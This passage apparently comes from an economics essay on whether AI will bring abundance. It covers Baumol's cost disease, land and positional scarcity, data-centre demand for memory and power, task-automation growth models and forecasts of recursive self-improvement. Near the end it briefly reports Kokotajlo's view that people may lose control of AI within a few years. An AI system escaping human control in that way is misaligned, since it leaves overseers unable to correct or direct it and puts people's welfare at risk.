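| 4,000 | 200 shirts | 80 percent | 1,600 | 20 percent |
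| 8,000 | 400 shirts | 89 percent | 1,778 | 11 percent |

In the second row, people have a third more of both goods even though school looks twice as expensive, so "disease" is a slightly unfair name for the effect. But each doubling adds less than the one before, and the country can never have more than 2,000 school places, however good the machines get, because it has only 100 people who could teach.

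If people instead always spent half their income on each good, nobody would change jobs. The number of shirts would double each time, the number of school places would stay at 1,000, and growth would not slow. How much the slow sector limits growth therefore depends on how willing people are to buy more of the cheap good in place of the expensive one.

American consumer prices roughly fit Baumol's account. Between the start of 2000 and the end of 2025, they rose by about 90 percent overall. Television prices fell by more than 95 percent after adjustment for quality, while shelter rose by about 120 percent, medical care rose by about 130 percent, and college tuition nearly tripled. Hourly wages rose by 131 percent. The price of a service that takes as much labour as ever should rise about as fast as wages, and the price of medical care did. Tuition rose faster, which needs a further explanation,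 such as cuts in state funding. Many students, though, get grants and pay less than the listed price.

Unlike earlier machines, AI may speed up the slow sectors themselves. The Swedish breast-screening trial, in which radiologists had 44 percent fewer scans to read, is encouraging. An AI that is good at teaching may do more for abundance than one that is excellent at producing something already cheap. In the last row of the table, doubling shirts per worker again would add only 6 percent to the output of both goods, while letting each teacher teach 40 pupils equally well would add 80 percent.

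### Land and position

AI cannot readily make more land in the middle of a popular city. Suppose a city has room for only 1,000 flats, and each sells for $400,000, of which $150,000 pays for the building and $250,000 for the land. If robots halve the cost of building, the same 1,000 buyers will still pay $400,000 each, so the price does not change. The land under each flat is then worth $325,000, so the landowners collect the entire saving.

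Whether this happens depends partly on the law. If the city allowed taller buildings, cheap construction would add flats, and sellers would have to lower their prices to fill them. That supports Karpf's argument that zoning, more than labour, keeps city homes expensive. Technology can also help by making more places desirable, as when a self-driving car in which people can sleep or work makes a distant suburb more practical to live in.

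The economist Fred Hirsch described a kind of scarcity that is harder to end in his 1976 book *Social Limits to Growth*. He called some goods positional because their value depends on other people not having them. He compared the competition for them to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better. An AI tutor might teach every pupil in a town more chemistry, which is a real gain, but the town's medical school would still admit only the top 20.

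Hirsch's argument applies more to some advocates' promises than to others. Positional wants are an obstacle to Musk's castles, which would be less grand if every house on the street were one, but not to plentiful dentistry, because a filling is just as useful when the neighbours have had their teeth fixed too.

### What the data centres make more expensive

For now, AI is also making some goods scarcer. Carollo and colleagues find that demand from data centres has pushed up the prices of direct inputs such as memory chips, and they expect that prices may keep rising for a time because manufacturers can't expand fast enough. Phones and laptops need memory too, so the boom is raising costs in the industry that best shows how technology makes things cheaper. This shortage should ease as manufacturers build more factories, but the supply of land can't be expanded in the same way.

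Electricity is harder to judge. *Data Centers* (Collyns, 2026) cites a projection that American data-centre capacity will grow from 57 gigawatts in 2026 to 240 in 2032. If the additional capacity ran at full power all the time, which it won't, it would use nearly two-fifths as much electricity as the whole country uses now. Companies can train models wherever power is cheap, but to avoid delays they need to answer users' requests from data centres fairly near cities.

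PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, D.C., holds auctions to secure enough power stations to meet future demand. The price rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to about $270 for 2025–26, and PJM's independent monitor attributed most of the later year's cost to data centres. But researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that from 2019 to 2024, retail prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew faster, because the extra sales helped cover the grid's fixed costs. Data centres can therefore lower bills where the grid has spare capacity, but raise them where it has none. Spare capacity may not last long with growth as fast as Collyns describes.

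### The slowest task limits output

Optimists can reasonably reply that Baumol's argument depends on some work remaining hard to automate. If AI and robots could teach, nurse, build and do research, no slow sector would hold back the rest. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses a model to examine how an economy might reach that point.

In their model, production consists of many tasks, and people or machines can do each one. The tasks are complements, so doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another. For example, the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, and better engines would not have saved it. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well tasks can replace each other. It is 0 when people need tasks in fixed proportions, like the shirts and school places in the table, and 1 when spending shares stay constant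 as prices change. Jones and Tonetti set σ to 0.3.

They then ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share *s* of GDP, and nothing else changed:

output after ÷ output before = (1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Software is about 2 percent of GDP. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5, unlimited free software would make the country only 2 percent richer, and if σ is 0.3, less than 1 percent richer. Jones gives a precedent for such a surprisingly small gain. A desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but people have not become 100 million times more productive.

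If AI did all the mental work that now makes up a third of GDP, output would rise by about 19 percent with σ at 0.3 and by 50 percent with σ at 0.5. With σ at 0.75, it would more than triple. So the forecast depends heavily on σ, which economists know only roughly.

The calculation also leaves out what the displaced office workers would do next. If they moved into the remaining tasks and were as productive there as the people already doing them, the 19 percent gain would become about 78 percent. A lawyer who retrains as an electrician may be less productive than existing electricians, so the true gain would be lower than 78 percent, but 19 percent is too low if most of the displaced workers find other work.

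### When machines take over the last tasks

Jones and Tonetti also simulate a future in which automation speeds up the research that leads to more automation. In one version, machines keep improving at tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do, which is Jones and Tonetti's estimate for American business since 1950. Growth then rises from 2 percent a year to just 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are only 13 percent above their old trend. In the other version, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, which is 9.5 points a year faster than people. Growth then passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040.

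Long-run growth depends on whether machines can do the last few tasks. If people must always do 3 percent of all tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work. If machines can do everything, they can also build more machines without human labor, and growth accelerates without limit. In the computer version, income becomes infinite before 2060, which means the model no longer describes anything possible. In the slower version, the paths with and without permanent human tasks look the same for 75 years, so today's growth figures can't show which path the economy is on.

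The estimates of past automation are shaky. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list tasks and judge how far each had been automated in different years, and they call this measurement "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half what they estimated, their minimum estimate of the machines' lead across American business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

Critics object more to the simulations' assumed pace of automation. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier than Jones will consider, and therefore predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously each group takes bottlenecks.

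Bottlenecks may limit the gains from AI. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026) reports an estimate by the economist Ben Jones and co-authors of how much output could rise if AI did all research work that needs no physical activity. The increase could be as much as 15-fold in computer science and statistics, but only three- or fourfold in chemistry and biology, where somebody still has to run the experiments. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect people's ability to check AI's work to be the limit on growth. These bottlenecks may not be permanent, since a robot that can run a laboratory would remove one of them.

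Full automation would not determine who benefits. The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) examines an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. He finds that wages approach the cost of the computing power needed to do the same job, while labour's share of income falls towards zero. Output could be enormous, but a person who owned no computers, shares or land would depend on those wages or on public payments.

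### Competence and coordination

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, offers another reason why very capable AI has changed the economy so little. It distinguishes competence, meaning skill at particular tasks, from coordination, the ability to work well with others. More competence raises each worker's output, while better coordination lets a firm use more workers before meetings and misunderstandings outweigh the benefits of dividing up the work.

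In their illustrative example, coordination is a score *y*, and the best size for a firm is 1.75 ÷ (1 − *y*) − 1. The example's ordinary workers score 0.75, which gives a firm of six. A score of 0.95 gives 34, and 0.99 gives 174. At or above the threshold of 1, there is no best size because every added worker makes the others more productive, and in a large enough market a single giant AI firm takes over. The other threshold is the point at which AI exceeds every human at the tasks themselves.

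The example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. Coders are poor at writing and writers are poor at coding, so each is weak alone, but together they can beat an AI that is better than the average person at both. Wages are in units of what it costs to run one copy of the AI:

| AI's ability | Coder's or writer's wage | Coordinator's wage |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.15 | 2.41 |
| Equal to the average person working alone | 2.90 | 1.30 |
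| Better than everyone at both tasks, but no better at coordination | 0.39 | 0.48 |

People in all three rows still have jobs, which is why Imas expects AI to affect wages before employment. If AI then also crosses the coordination threshold, the coordinators lose their work too. These are scenarios, not forecasts, and the lower wages in the table do not always make workers poorer. By the paper's formula, the price of the product falls by about a third between the first two rows, so a coder can still buy about as much of it as before. The lower wage would matter more to a coder who wanted a flat in the city with 1,000 flats.

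Companies' experience in late 2026 suggests that coordination is a real limit. In *The Organizational AI Gap*, Mollick (2026) says executives have told him that teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times more productive, while their companies as a whole have not. These are anecdotes about the most impressive teams, but they fit the model. Imas and colleagues also cite the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who credits cooperation between agents with less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs in frontier AI.

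### Explosive growth within years, or around 2040

People who expect the bottlenecks to disappear soon usually think AI will remove them by improving itself. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel defends his forecast of superintelligence by 2030. He agrees with sceptics that current models are less productive because their ability to learn on the job is limited, but he doesn't expect this limitation to last.

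Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, interviewed two forecasters who disagree about how quickly AI will advance. Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027. He expects progress then to accelerate so much that AI's current weaknesses soon disappear. Ege Erdil, of Google DeepMind, has a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil sees about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 percent.

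Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether better software alone could keep progress accelerating with a fixed supply of computing power. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to make this likely within three years. If experiments on large numbers of chips are the slowest step in AI research, additional brilliant researchers will mostly wait for chips, and the weak-link argument applies to AI research itself. If researchers can find ways to learn as much from far fewer experiments, Kokotajlo's date becomes much more plausible.

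Erdil is not sceptical about AI. Full automation by 2040 would be faster than any earlier economic transformation, and he and Kokotajlo agree that society needs a plan for it. Kokotajlo does not see the speed as good news, because he thinks people will probably lose control of AI within a few years unless companies slow down substantially. If people lose control, economic growth might not make them any richer.

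Even a superintelligence would need time to build houses, power stations and robots, so we can't predict rents from a forecast about AI research. Erdil's one prediction about physical work is that by next year AI will be able to control robots that do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Progress on such jobs would be better evidence about the cost of care and construction than another mathematical proof by AI.
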